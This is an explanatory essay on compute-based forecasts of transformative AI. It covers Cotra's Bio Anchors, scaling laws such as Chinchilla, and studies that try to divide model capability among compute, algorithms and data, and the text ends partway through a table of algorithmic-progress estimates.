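# Can AI Capability Be Divided into Compute, Algorithms and Data? The Case For and Against Compute-Based Forecasts

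## How a compute-based forecast works

A compute-based forecast is an estimate of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of capability, based on when developers will be able to afford the computing power to train it. The forecaster estimates how much computation the training would take, projects how much computation money will buy in each coming year, allows for improvements in method, and finds the date when developers can afford the required amount. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report of more than 200 pages usually called Bio Anchors. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, arrived at a median date close to 2050.

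### Training and what it costs

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are very long calculations containing adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. To train a language model, developers feed text into the network, which predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). A procedure called stochastic gradient descent then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This process repeats over hundreds of billions of tokens. The model's abilities come from this repetition rather than being programmed by hand, and the repetition uses most of the computation.

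Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in a training run, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a machine works. Training a language model takes roughly six FLOP per parameter per token. About two of these are the multiplication and addition that each parameter takes part in when the network reads a token, and about four go to working out how to correct the parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, had 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers by six gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Numbers this large are easiest to think about in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

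Several observations persuaded forecasters to base their forecasts on compute. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 explainer from a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that many of the designs behind the deep-learning boom were decades old and became competitive only when researchers had enough compute to run them at scale. Compute had also grown by a factor of about ten billion since 2010, while the efficiency of algorithms, on the measure then available, had improved 44-fold since 2012. Researchers had also found scaling laws, fitted formulas in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as its size, data and compute increase.

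The historical observations are correlations. Bigger runs generally also had more data and newer methods, so we cannot isolate the effect of compute from them. Scaling laws are better evidence because the experimenters deliberately vary the size of the run while keeping the method fixed, but they measure prediction error rather than the ability to do a job. Compute is also convenient to use, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because anyone can count FLOP, whereas "algorithms" and "data" have no standard unit.

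### From a requirement to a date

A compute-based forecast starts with the requirement, R, which is the training compute developers would need to build a system of the target level using the methods of some reference year. R is by far the hardest number to obtain.

Next comes the supply. In year t, the compute available for the largest training run is

C(t) = S(t) × P(t) × T(t)

where S is the money a developer puts into hardware for the run, P is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware delivers, and T is the length of the run in seconds. The forecaster extrapolates each from its own history. Spending can grow quickly while investors are keen, but it eventually runs into the size of the economy. Operations per dollar rise as chips improve. Run length has less room, because a developer who trains for several years ends up with a model built on old chips and old methods.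 (Cotra worked with a price per operation and gave run length no term of its own.)

Then the forecaster adjusts for algorithmic progress. Suppose a new network design reaches the old design's performance with a third of the compute. Its compute-equivalent gain is 3: using it is as good as having three times the hardware. If the gain is 3 in a small experiment and still 3 in a run a million times larger, it is a constant multiplier, and the forecaster can carry it straight over to the frontier. On the same view separate improvements compound, so that a gain of 3 and a gain of 2 make a gain of 6. Write A(t) for the product of all the gains since the reference year. Effective compute is then

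E(t) = A(t) × C(t)

and the forecast date is the first year in which E(t) reaches R. Tom Davidson's later model of AI takeoff, which Open Philanthropy published, defines effective compute in just this way, with the illustration that one FLOP spent using 2025 software might be worth ten spent using 2020 software. Cotra kept the books on the other side, lowering the requirement each year instead of raising the supply. With a constant multiplier it makes no difference which one does.

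The growth rates deserve as much attention as the compute requirement. In Epoch AI's summary of Cotra's assumptions for the years after 2025, spending doubles every two years, the price of compute halves every two and a half, and efficiency doubles every two to three. Together these give about 1.3 doublings a year, so effective compute grows roughly two and a half times annually, or tenfold about every two and a half years. At that rate, setting the requirement a thousand times too high shifts the forecast by less than eight years, whereas the error from a wrong growth rate increases with every order of magnitude still to be crossed. Cotra also set limits that slow later growth. Spending on a training run is capped at 1% of the largest country's GDP, prices level off after improving by six orders of magnitude, and efficiency has its own limit.

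### Moravec and Kurzweil

The idea of using the brain to estimate how much compute AI needs is older than deep learning. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated in *Mind Children* (1988) that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^13 operations per second. He started from the retina, whose detection of edges and motion he knew roughly how to program, and scaled up to the whole brain. Extending the trend in computer prices, he expected supercomputers to reach that power by 2010 and personal computers by 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, and he expected an ordinary personal computer to match that by about 2020.

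Both of them compared the speed of computers with the speed of the brain. A machine as fast as a brain might be able to run a mind, but the comparison doesn't explain where the program would come from. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to find that program by training. Training means running the model over and over, so the answer is many orders of magnitude larger than the computation a brain does in one second.

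### Six readings of the brain's training

Cotra's target was a "transformative model", a single trained model that would have as much impact as the Industrial Revolution once people ran many copies of it. In 2020 terms, she pictured a model that could speed up economic growth tenfold. The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so she asked how much computation went into producing one. Because there is no single correct way to count that, she counted it six ways and called each a biological anchor. For each anchor, she produced a probability distribution over the compute required to train such a model with 2020 methods.

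The lifetime anchor gives the lowest estimate of training compute. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second and a person takes about a billion seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10^24 FLOP, only ten times what DeepMind used in 2019 to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft-playing system. Cotra thought this was too low. Existing models needed far more experience than people do (GPT-3 got through about a hundred human lifetimes of reading), evolution probably gives babies useful expectations at birth, and artefacts tend to take far more resources to make than their natural counterparts. She therefore raised the median by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily". She then cut off the low end of the distribution, reasoning that if 10^23 FLOP were enough to train a transformative model, some company would already have trained one. The final median was near 10^28 FLOP.

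Most of her weight went on three neural-network anchors, which borrow the brain's running speed and leave its history aside. The formula is

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

with P now standing for the number of parameters. F is the computation the model does per "subjective second", the time in which it takes in as much as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it around 10^16, ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for engineers being less good at this than evolution. P follows from the ratio of computation to parameters in existing networks, and comes to about 3 × 10^14, a little below the number of synapses in a brain. K × P^α is the number of training examples needed, a scaling law fitted to past results, with α close to 0.8. H is the effective horizon length: how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model made it better or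 worse.

As a smaller example, Cotra estimated what it would cost to train a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumed a network of about three billion parameters, between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, that uses 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, and she set the horizon at one hour of play. With K at 1,700, the scaling law implies that the model needs about 65 billion hour-long examples. Training would therefore take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, or $200 million at the prices she used. She thought this cost was enough to explain why nobody had trained such a model.

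The horizon, H, was Cotra's largest uncertainty for the transformative model, and she let it range from one second to a billion seconds. If a model can learn most of what matters by predicting the next word, feedback arrives almost immediately and H is a few seconds. The case for long horizons starts from how inefficiently current systems learn. OpenAI's Dota-playing system needed 7,000 years of simulated play, while a human professional needs a few years of practice. A model that can take over an arbitrary job, or do research in a new field, probably has to learn as efficiently as people do. Cotra doubted that anyone would write such a learning procedure by hand, so training would have to find it. Evolution produced the human learning procedure by selecting over whole generations, so each training "example" may need to last months or years.

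She saw several ways around this. Models can imitate people who already plan well, or learn from their ratings, and a long piece of reasoning may break into short steps that a model can learn one at a time. The Dota system was trained with a horizon of about two minutes and still beat strong human players at a game that lasts about twenty minutes. She divided the range into short, medium and long bands, each spanning a factor of a thousand, and the medians rise by about three and a half orders of magnitude from one band to the next.

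The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed and a horizon of one to 32 years but replaces the parameter count with the 750 million bytes of the human genome. The rationale is that evolution searched among compact recipes for brains, which are far fewer than all possible brains. Cotra was sceptical because a network that did so much computation per parameter would look nothing like existing ones. She also argued that if the idea were right, the model that learns video games quickly should cost a couple of million dollars instead of $200 million, and someone should already have built it.

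The evolution anchor, the last and largest, is the computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 10^16 seconds of evolutionary time by an average population of 10^21 creatures, each about as powerful as a nematode worm at 10^4 FLOP per second, to get 10^41 FLOP. Some sources give other figures, such as the 10^45 in Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* The table gives the medians and weights in Cotra's own report.

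| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Feedback within 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback within about 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
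| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback over weeks to decades | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | no estimate | 10% |

### The median near 2050

The weights are judgements, as Cotra acknowledged. She treated the long-horizon network as the cautious default and put about an 80% chance on that network, or something needing less compute, being enough. She gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected the shortcuts to cut a horizon of months by two or three orders of magnitude, and thought five or six less likely. She could see how someone else might put the 80% figure closer to a third.

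Mixing the six distributions by these weights gives a single distribution of compute requirements for 2020. For each later year, the model shifts that distribution down to allow for algorithmic progress and compares it with the compute that some developer could then afford. The probability for that year is the share of the distribution that this compute would cover. Epoch AI reports the output as about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with the median at 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. The 10% weight on "none of these" adds nothing to these probabilities, because she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

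Strictly, the forecast estimates only when the compute for one training run will become affordable. Cotra used that date as a guide to when transformative AI would arrive. She warned that it probably overstates the chances in the near term, when there has been no time to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and understates them later, when researchers may have found cheaper methods. In the post releasing the work, *Draft report on AI timelines*, she described the numbers as "very much in flux". Her date now looks late, mainly because methods improved faster than she assumed, but the structure of her forecast is still used. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* has the same parts (investment, hardware prices, algorithmic progress and a compute requirement) and differs mainly in deriving the requirement from scaling laws instead of comparisons with the brain.

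### Four assumptions

A calculation of this kind yields a date only if four things are true, or near enough.

A compute-based forecast assumes that once a developer has the necessary compute, algorithms and data, nothing else will hold the system back for long. Bio Anchors has no term for knowledge that takes a society generations to build up, or for practice in handling physical objects. If either is a bottleneck, developers could have the required compute for years before the capability appeared.

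A compute-based forecast also requires each input's contribution to be independent of the others. The forecaster extends the trends in spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress separately, then multiplies the results. This works only if the contribution of a better algorithm doesn't depend on how much compute or which data it is used with.

A compute-based forecast requires efficiency to act as a multiplier on compute. This is a more specific assumption than separation, because a given improvement in methods must multiply effective compute by the same factor at every scale. If an improvement has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 in a small experiment and 30 at the frontier, A(t) has no single value, and a rate of progress measured on small models is the wrong rate for the runs being forecast.

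The target also has to be definite, because R is a threshold and the forecast date is when it is crossed. Even sympathetic accounts of Bio Anchors define the target differently. Cotra meant a model with the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, is about systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* describes the question as when "human-level AI" would arrive. These may not be the same thing, and a single FLOP requirement may not fit all of them.

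## What it means to divide capability among compute, algorithms and data

People who argue about whether compute and efficiency are separate multipliers often end up attributing a percentage of AI progress to compute and the rest to better algorithms and data. These percentages are easy to misuse because the same records can support very different ones. They can differ partly because the question "how much is due to compute?" has at least three possible meanings.

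### Three meanings of "due to compute"

Dividing capability can mean explaining the differences between existing models. For example, if one model scores 80% on a test and another scores 40%, the question is whether the better one had a larger training run or better methods. The answer depends on which models are compared. If every developer had used the same amount of compute on its latest model, compute would explain none of the differences among those models, even though none of them would exist without it.

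We can also ask what caused capability to grow over time. The best model of 2025 was far better than the best of 2022, and we might want to split that gain among the things that changed. If all developers increased an input at the same rate, it would explain little of the variation between models within any one year but much of the growth across years.

Dividing capability can also mean asking what would happen if one input stopped growing while the others continued to grow. Forecasters need this answer most, because spending on compute, for example, may level off during the years they forecast. It is also the hardest answer to get, because nobody has observed AI development under those conditions. Forecasters can get it from records of past models only if the inputs don't influence one another, so that researchers would have found the same methods at the same time without bigger computers.

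### Four answers from one history

Even with perfect measurements, there is no unique answer to how much each factor contributed to growth in capability. Suppose that capability equals compute times efficiency, as a compute-based forecast assumes. Over some period, compute rises from 1 to 100 and efficiency from 1 to 10, so capability rises from 1 to 1,000.

Capability has grown by three orders of magnitude, two from compute and one from efficiency, so on a logarithmic scale compute accounts for 67% of the growth and efficiency for 33%.

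In ordinary units capability has grown by 999, and each input's share depends on which one we raise first. If compute goes first, it raises capability from 1 to 100, a gain of 99. Efficiency then raises it from 100 to 1,000, a gain of 900, or about 90% of the total. If efficiency goes first, it adds only 9, and compute adds the other 990. In practice both rose together, so the history gives no reason to prefer either order.

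A standard solution is to average over the possible orders. The result is called the Shapley value, after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint project. Here compute is credited with 544.5, the average of 99 and 990, and efficiency with 454.5, the average of 900 and 9.

| Accounting rule | Compute | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithms | 67% | 33% |
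| Ordinary units, compute rises first | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| Ordinary units, efficiency rises first | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary units, average of both orders (Shapley value) | 54.5% | 45.5% |

The Shapley value is a convention for dividing a gain that mostly needed both inputs. It treats the inputs evenly, but the 54.5% it produces is not a fact about how AI improved.

A different calculation holds one input fixed and measures how much of the gain is lost. Had compute stayed at 1, capability would have reached only 10, a loss of 99% of the gain. Had efficiency stayed at 1, the loss would have been 90%. The two losses can add up to 189% because the inputs multiply, so most of the gain disappears if either one is held fixed.

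Logarithms have an advantage if the inputs truly multiply, because the order in which the inputs are counted then doesn't affect their shares. Each log share also gives the effect of freezing that input, so freezing compute would remove two of the three orders of magnitude. A forecaster who uses log shares to predict the effect of a compute slowdown is therefore assuming that the multipliers are separate. If efficiency depends on compute, the effect of a future freeze will differ from the share calculated from the past.

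### The Chinchilla law

The toy formula leaves out data. The most widely used formula that includes it is the Chinchilla law, named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite model. A sets the size of the penalty, and α sets how fast it shrinks as the model grows. B and β do the same for the penalty for finite data. Training compute C is roughly 6ND, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

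Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted these constants to more than 400 training runs, but the values they published were inaccurate. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. They traced the error to an optimisation routine that stopped too early and an exponent that was rounded too coarsely. The published constants implied that a developer should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20 and found much the same ratio using two other methods. The refitted constants also give about 20. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered the original analysis to test whether its conclusions would change, and it also supports DeepMind's guidance.

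The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla itself has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Its penalty is 0.081 for finite size and 0.075 for finite data, so its predicted loss is 1.974. At that loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the correct next token is about 14%. Now suppose the developer has ten times the compute.

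| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.974 |
| Larger model, same text | 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.929 |
| Same model, more text | 70 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.931 |
| Both increased equally | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | 1.921 |
| Half the model, twice the text | 35 billion | 2.8 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.979 |

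The last row matters most for the three-way division. Doubling the text doubles the compute unless the model is halved, which in this example makes the loss slightly worse. Because compute is the product of model size and the quantity of data, listing "more compute" and "more data" as separate drivers of progress counts the same tokens twice. Finding a better balance between N and D does count as an efficiency gain, as when developers moved to Chinchilla's proportions from an earlier rule that favoured larger models.

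Data quality, meaning how much a model learns from each token, could be an independent factor. The formula has no variable for it. Quality instead affects the constants, which take fixed values when the formula is fitted to one dataset.

The quantity of data can still limit progress. If the developer cannot get more than 1.4 trillion tokens of new text, the data penalty stays at 0.075, and no increase in model size will bring the loss below 1.892. Accounting for past growth would not reveal this limit, because developers could raise both factors in the past. Freezing one factor can therefore slow progress more than its share of past growth suggests.

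The third decimals in the table aren't reliable. Besiroglu and colleagues give E a standard error of 0.03, more than a third of either penalty in the Chinchilla example, and B a standard error of about 1,300. The uncertainty also grows quickly outside the measured range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four sets of training runs from earlier work and searched for other constants that fit each set at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. When they extended the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the set. Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure misses the best fit, but better optimisation doesn't remove the problem. On synthetic data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by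 a factor of 75. A forecaster who extrapolates from a single fit may therefore misestimate the compute requirement by one or two orders of magnitude, even before considering uncertainty about algorithms.

The formula also assumes that parameters and data act separately, since each has its own term. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, tested this at Meta on a published grid of 404 training runs and found that additional parameters help more when there is more text to train on. They propose raising the sum of the two penalties to a power k, fitted from the data:

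L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law, and any other value lets the two inputs interact. The change cut the error by roughly half or more in predictions for larger models or longer training runs. For runs that were both larger and longer than those in the grid, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on a second grid trained for the study, but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the published one. The Chinchilla law predicts well in the middle of the grid but is off by several percent where model size and data are badly out of proportion. Treating the two inputs as separate is a fair approximation for ordinary training runs, but a poor one for lopsided runs like those in the middle rows of the table.

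### How much compute explains in real models

Prediction error is some distance from what people mean by capability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, instead divided up scores on a test. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, most of them from a public leaderboard of models that anyone can download. For each one they had its training compute, calculated as 6ND, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. They then fitted the regression

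log-odds of score = constant + b × log10(compute) + period effect + developer effect + residual

The log-odds of a score p are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), a scale on which gains near 0% or 100% count for more than equal gains near 50%. The period effect, estimated for three spans of nine months to a year, captures methods that spread through the whole field. The developer effect, the "secret sauce" of the paper's title, captures whatever lets one company consistently get more from its compute than another, including good datasets and teacher models. The residual is everything particular to a single model.

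Tenfold more compute is associated with a rise of 0.79 in log-odds, enough to take a model from 50% to about 69%. The formula adds every other effect to log compute, so each can be expressed as an equivalent increase in compute. The gain from methods shared across the field between the first and last periods was equivalent to using 7.5 times as much compute. DeepSeek's advantage over small developers was equivalent to 2.3 times as much compute, and Microsoft's to about 60 times as much. Within one company, after allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much from its compute as one at the 10th.

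Mertens and colleagues used a Shapley decomposition to attribute the differences between language models on the leaderboard to groups of variables. They measured how much more of the variation in log-odds the regression explains when each group is added, and averaged over the orders in which the groups can be added. Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation, more than any other measured factor, but the residual is larger, at 47%. Across the 122 models from major developers, compute explains 45%. Developer effects explain 14–34% and shared progress 3–10%, depending on the sample.

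The paper's best-known figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance differences at the frontier, comes from another calculation. Mertens and colleagues took the top-scoring models from the first and last periods, Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. For each model, they added up the estimated components of its score in log-odds and calculated compute's share of the total, which was 77% for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5. These are shares of a model's level of performance, and MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a summary from Thompson's own research group, accordingly gives the figure as 80 to 90% of "performance".

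Any share of a capability level depends on where one starts counting. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if one counts compute from about 10^18 FLOP, near the low end of the range in the paper's plots. Counting from 10^21 FLOP would give about 62% and 84%.

Their breakdown of the change between the two models is a better guide to growth. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed +2.9, shared progress +0.7, developer effects +0.3 and the residual −1.3. By this breakdown, compute accounts for more than the entire rise, and GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its size, date and developer.

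Away from the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They tracked the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% on the exam. The compute required fell by a factor of 50, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, and by a factor of nearly 8,000 when they included small developers. Since compute was falling, all of the improvement came from other sources, in roughly equal parts from shared progress and developer effects. Some of that improvement may still depend on compute, because a small model that learns from a larger one's outputs benefits from the larger one's training run, which 6ND leaves out. Even within the same industry and years, then, the main source of progress depends on whether one looks at the largest training runs or the smallest ones that reach a given score.

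The study answers the question about differences between models and, for a pair of top scorers, the question about growth, but it doesn't establish what would happen if compute stood still. Mertens and colleagues suggest that frontier progress may slow significantly if growth in compute slows. They may well be right, but this assumes that efficiency would keep improving at the same rate as before. They ran one test that bears on separation, letting the effect of compute differ by period. The coefficient rose from 0.64 in the first period to 0.80 in the last, but the difference of 0.16 had a standard error of 0.19 and was not statistically significant. The data are therefore compatible with a constant multiplier and also with one that changed by a fairly large amount.

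The frontier figure also has weaknesses. Llama 2 70B was the best model in the dataset for its period, but OpenAI had already released the considerably stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. The 5,000-fold increase in compute between the two chosen models is therefore larger than the increase at the true frontier.

The compute figure for GPT-4.5 also looks too high. OpenAI hasn't published one, so Mertens and colleagues used an estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, or about 4 × 10^27, from the website LifeArchitect.ai, their source for 16 models, mostly large proprietary ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations per second at the usual precision, so 100,000 of them running at full rated speed for 165 days would perform only 1.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Training runs usually achieve less than half the rated speed.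 The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's dataset was xAI's Grok-3, which came out in the same month as GPT-4.5.

If the true figure is nearer 3 × 10^26, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to about 2.0 of the 2.5, and most of GPT-4.5's apparent inefficiency disappears. Compute would still be by far the largest contributor. Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the 16 estimated models, with DeepSeek V3 as the final model, and report the same ordering. Their table for that case is little help in estimating compute's share, because its components add up to 1.2 but the printed total is 2.5.

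A less obvious problem is that the same coefficient is used for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models at the median size, tenfold more compute was associated with a gain of 1.10 in log-odds among the smaller models and only 0.47 among the larger ones. Applying the second figure to the two frontier models attributes about 1.7 of the 2.5 to compute and about 0.8 to shared progress, which makes shared progress equivalent to roughly fifty times the compute instead of 7.5 times. That estimate rests on 61 models and is very rough, but it uses the kind of model that the claim is about, and it puts compute's share of growth closer to two-thirds than to the whole.

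The division also depends on which test is used to measure capability. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found a similar frontier share for compute (73–75%), but larger gains from shared progress (a factor of 11) and far more variation between models (a factor of 186). Coding tests might have given different results again, and a study that used them might not have chosen GPT-4.5 as its frontier model. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic.

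The sample also leaves out reasoning models, which do much of their computation while answering. Mertens and colleagues had no record of that computation. When they added ten such models anyway, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though it remained the largest factor. The data also end in March 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5 later that year. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although its total development compute, including experiments, was probably higher. If the sample had run a few months longer, it could have ended with a better model that had a smaller training run, which would have considerably changed the calculation for the frontier.

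### Whether the relation between compute and scores stays put

Another way to study growth in capability is to plot test scores against compute and see whether the curve shifts over time. If the curve stays in place, better scores come from more compute. If it rises, something other than compute is raising it.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, did this with about 5,000 existing evaluations of downloadable models and more than 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. They counted only the compute used in pre-training, the long stage of next-token prediction, but took the scores after post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or work through problems. They estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of models at a given level of compute do not exceed. Models with the same pre-training compute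 can score very differently, so an average would have revealed little about what is possible. They also avoided using the single best score, because it rises merely when more people try and because outliers are common. One model with a billion parameters scored 48% on the mathematics test, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 8%.

The boundary follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 FLOP, it is 83% on IFEval (instruction following), 54% on MATH Level 5, 56% on MMLU-Pro and 42% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions).

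To test whether the boundary was stable over time, the team sorted the leaderboard models into four periods by date, drew the boundary from one period, and checked what fraction of the next period's models fell below it. On four benchmarks (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, and the reasoning tests BBH and MUSR), the fraction stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than expected on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. When the team evaluated another 2,400 models, released up to March 2026, the old boundaries mostly held, with mathematics again the main exception.

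This is good evidence that compute was a reliable guide to the best attainable score for some abilities. It is weaker than it first appears because the rolling tests compare neighbouring periods, most of them three months long, and slow improvement in methods is hard to see over three months. The measure also gives fairly good results to poor predictors. A flat line that ignores compute misses the intended coverage in the following period by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for the curve.

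Zhang's stable boundary for MMLU-Pro is compatible with the 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues found on the same exam, because the two studies cover different dates. In the Mertens regression, the period effect was 0.70 for models from late 2023 to mid-2024 and 0.69 for models from then until March 2025, so the whole gain had occurred by the middle period. Zhang and colleagues start their comparisons at about that point. Both teams drew heavily on the same leaderboard, so this isn't independent confirmation, but it suggests that shared progress comes in bursts. A forecaster who measured it over a single year could therefore find a large gain or none.

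The two kinds of benchmark also differ in how much models gain from tuning after pre-training. Tuning adds little on MMLU-Pro, where models straight from pre-training already score close to the boundary, but it adds a lot on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where they score well below it. Pre-training compute should therefore look especially important on MMLU-Pro, the exam on which Mertens and colleagues based their headline result.

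Progress looks different when models are grouped by size rather than by training compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the start and end of their data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Yet they also report that the mathematics boundary moved mainly at the high-compute end, with little sign of improvement for small training runs. One likely explanation is that some small models have large training runs. Training compute is about six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a developer can use an enormous amount of compute on a 13-billion-parameter model by training it on more text. The improvement in small models may partly reflect that developers now train them for much longer.

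Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying dimensions captured about 95% of the variation across the six benchmarks, and that only one of the three rose clearly with compute. They note that compute isn't the only driver, and that a new training recipe or architecture could raise the boundary with the same amount of compute. Their curves describe what developers achieved with a given amount of compute using the methods of the time, so they are useful for planning the next training run but much less useful for forecasting across several orders of magnitude.

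## Whether algorithmic progress can be separated from compute

Forecasting across several orders of magnitude requires knowing how fast methods improve as well as how fast compute grows. Published estimates of algorithmic progress in language models run from about 3× to 20× a year. At 3× a year, reaching a given level of performance takes a third of the compute it took a year earlier. Extrapolating such a rate is safe only if it doesn't depend on how fast compute grows, and recent experiments suggest that for the most important improvements it does.

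### How researchers estimate the rate

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to train old and new designs to the same score and compare the compute they need. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image classifiers, using the accuracy of AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 set off the deep-learning boom. By 2019 the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, a halving every 16 months or about 1.7× a year. Cotra drew on this result for Bio Anchors. The measured gain depends partly on how efficiently the baseline was trained, and would have been 30× if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 passes through the training images. The method also measures progress at only one level of performance, which was low by 2019 standards.

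Another approach is to fit a formula to models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known results on the same standard texts. They took the Chinchilla law and replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities:

N_eff = N × e^(a(Y − Y0)) and D_eff = D × e^(b(Y − Y0))

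Y is the year of publication, Y0 is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods make each parameter and each token more effective. Compute is proportional to N × D, so efficiency grows at the rate a + b. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

This formula assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, so all developers have equally good methods at any one time, and that those methods help by the same factor at every scale. A compute-based forecast needs both assumptions to be true. The team tried roughly 90 versions of the formula, including some in which the exponents changed over time, so that the gain would vary with scale. The constant multiplier predicted held-out models best, with an R² of about 0.91 (1 would be perfect), but the alternatives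 typically scored between 0.88 and 0.91. On this evidence, the historical record is barely enough to distinguish a constant multiplier from one that grows with compute.

Researchers can also fix a level of capability, plot the compute of the models that reached it against their release dates, and measure the slope. Few benchmarks stay informative for long enough to measure such a trend, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 2025) combined 38 of them into one scale. They gave each model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, reaching 50% when the two are equal. They fitted this curve to 1,324 scores from 179 models. Also in 2025, Aaron Scher estimated algorithmic progress from trends at fixed capability, and Whitfill, Snodin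 and Becker produced another statistical fit.

Anson Ho, the first author on two of these studies, converted all the results to yearly gains and compared them in an essay for Epoch AI's newsletter.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Reported range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, images | Retraining to a fixed score | 1.7× | Not given |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical fit | 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95% interval) |
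| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Statistical fit | 3× | 2× to 40× (95% interval) |
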